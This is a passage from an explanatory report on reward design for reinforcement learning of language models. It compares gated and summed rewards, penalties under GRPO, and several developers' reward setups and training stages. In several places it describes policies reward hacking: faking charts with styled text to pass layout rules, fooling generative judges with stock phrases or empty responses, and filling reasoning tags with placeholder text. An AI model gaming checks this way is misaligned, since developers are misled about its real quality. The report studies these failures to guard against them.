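| B: adequate, 95 words | 3 | Passes | 3.8 | 1.50 | +1.39 | +1.21 |
| C: poor, 60 words | 1 | Passes | 2.6 | 1.20 | −0.28 | +0.76 |
| D: adequate, 140 words | 3 | Fails | 1.8 | 0 | −1.39 | −0.99 |

Both methods rank B first, but they rank A and C differently. The sum makes the excellent long summary more likely and the poor short one less likely, and the gate does the reverse. Breaking the limit lowers the summed reward by 2 points, which a response can make up if the judge rates it at least 3.3 points higher, whereas no amount of quality makes up for a failure under the gate.

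A gate makes sense when breaking the rule makes a response useless, for example when another program has to read the output. A sum is better when the rule measures one quality among several. A gate gives no signal when every response breaks the rule. If all four summaries were too long, the gate would give them all 0, while the sum would still favour the better ones.

The Nvidia team adopted the gate because using the rule alone had lowered their policy's scores for general quality. A badly written summary got full reward as long as it was short enough. For a second model, which can answer with or without reasoning first, they used the rule by itself but trained with it only in the non-reasoning mode, where they thought the policy was less likely to exploit it.

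*CogEvol* scores slides by adding the judgement of a model that can read images to a rule-based score, which checks the layout for faults such as overlapping elements. The developers went through five versions of the rule as the policy learned to exploit each one. At one point the policy imitated charts with styled text, which the rules for charts didn't cover, so the developers added a penalty for fake charts. Scores from different versions aren't comparable, so they rescored all their baselines after every change.

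The weights in a sum can also be misleading, because a component's influence depends on how much its scores vary. *Qwen-AgentWorld* combines a rubric judge, whose scores run from 5 to 25, with a rule that gives 0 or 25, in a ratio of 9 to 1. If this means weights of 0.9 and 0.1, failing the rule lowers the reward by 2.5 points. The judge's score is five times its average rating on a scale from 1 to 5, so a policy that exploits the judge to raise that average by 0.6 gains 2.7 points, which more than offsets failing the rule. *Qwen-AgentWorld* describes the rule as an anchor against reward hacking, but with so little weight it could prevent only mild cases.

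Penalties can have the opposite problem. During preference training, the Nvidia team gave any response that mixed languages the lowest score in the batch minus 10. Suppose eight responses score 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 3. GRPO gives the responses that scored 1 and 3 advantages that are 4 apart. If one of the responses that scored 2 mixes languages, its score becomes −9, and the advantages of the responses that scored 1 and 3 are only 0.54 apart. The penalty reliably discourages mixing languages, but the policy learns much less about quality from such a group.

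Policies can also satisfy a gate without doing what its designers wanted. Feng and colleagues required the policy to put its reasoning between two tags before translating. Llama models and the translation-focused Tower models often put placeholder text there instead.

### What developers document

The table shows how four developers divide the work. Nvidia's report dates from 2025 and the others from 2026.

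| Model | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks | How the skills end up in one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | Rules and test cases | Generative judge with rubrics | More than ten specialists teach one model |
| GLM-5 | Right-or-wrong verdicts from judges or programs chosen for each domain | Rules, reward models and generative judges together | Successive stages, then distillation |
| Step 3.5 Flash | Rules for logic, code and instructions, and verifier models for science and maths | Generative judge that compares each response with a fixed one | Specialists teach one model, then more reinforcement learning |
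| Nemotron-Cascade | Rules and tests | Scalar reward model with 72 billion parameters | Successive stages |

For open-ended tasks, DeepSeek-R1 learned general preferences from reward models, but *DeepSeek-V4* reports that its developers no longer use scalar reward models, which need extensive human labelling. Instead, the policy judges its own outputs, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its writing. DeepSeek expects the policy's reasoning ability to help it judge and describes the scores as highly robust. However, a policy may overlook its own mistakes, so an independent judge would test that claim better.

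GLM-5's developers use all three kinds of reward because each has different strengths and weaknesses. They consider rules precise but limited to what a program can express, reward models efficient and consistent but easy to exploit, and generative judges harder to exploit but noisier. Other evidence only partly supports the claim that generative judges are harder to exploit, since several policies have learned to fool them with stock phrases or empty responses.

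StepFun adds safeguards to its judge. The judge lowers its score for long responses, and a response gets no reward if it invents citations, makes overconfident claims or uses language inconsistently. During the judge's training, a second model checks the judge's reasoning and reduces the judge's reward for reaching the right verdict by faulty logic. Over 200 training steps, this check improved the policy by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark.

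Three of the four developers use distillation, in which one model learns from others, to combine skills from separate training runs or stages. In GLM-5's version, the policy writes a response, and each token's advantage is the natural logarithm of the teacher model's probability for that token divided by the policy's. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the policy gives it 0.3, the advantage is +0.69. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4, it is −1.39. With separate teachers for mathematics and conversation, developers don't have to put the rewards for the two on one scale, but they still have to decide how much weight to give each teacher.

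These accounts come from developers that release their models' weights. They don't cover the rewards that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google use for their current models, and those rewards may be quite different.

### Whether training on one kind of task helps the other

*Nemotron-Cascade* has the most detailed evidence, because Wang and colleagues tested their models between stages. They trained on human preferences first, then on explicit instructions, mathematics, competitive programming and finally software repair. They put preferences first because this made responses shorter and less repetitive, which helped the policy finish its reasoning within the length limit. Mathematics came before programming partly because checking answers with rules is much faster than testing code.

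The table follows the 14-billion-parameter model. ArenaHard covers general requests, IFEval explicit instructions and LiveCodeBench competitive programming.

| After training on | ArenaHard | IFEval | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples only | 76.9 | 69.8 | 81.1 | 63.1 |
| Human preferences | 93.1 | 56.2 | 81.8 | 72.3 |
| Explicit instructions | 90.2 | 81.3 | 82.3 | 72.7 |
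| Mathematics | 89.3 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 72.4 |
| Programming and software repair | 89.5 | 81.9 | 83.3 | 74.6 |

Preference training improved the programming score by 9.2 points but the mathematics score by only 0.7. The programming gain was larger than that from the later mathematics and code stages combined, even though the preference prompts included no competitive programming. The team attributes such gains to less repetition and wordiness, so the policy may have become better at finishing its solutions within the length limit rather than at programming itself.

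The same stage lowered IFEval scores by 13.6 points, and by more than 20 in the two 8-billion-parameter models. Wang and colleagues suggest that the qualities the reward model scores highly can conflict with strict instructions. Training on instruction following then raised IFEval above its earlier level but lowered ArenaHard by 2.9 points, despite the gate. Later training on mathematics and programming barely changed ArenaHard, so training on checkable tasks did little harm to conversation in this model.

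The order of the stages also mattered. In an early study, the team trained on mathematics and code before preferences. They later found that a policy already trained on preferences was better at mathematics from the start and needed fewer steps to improve. Training on instructions before preferences gave much worse results than the order they chose.

Developers disagree about how much a policy forgets between stages. Wang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning preserves earlier skills, because the policy keeps training on its own responses and most rewards favour similar qualities. *GLM-5* reports that successive stages can gradually erode earlier skills, and its developers use the final distillation stage to recover them. Both can be right if forgetting depends mainly on how much the rewards conflict. In Nvidia's experiment, the only large drop came from a reward model whose preferences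 conflicted with explicit instructions, while stages with compatible rewards lowered scores by at most a few points.
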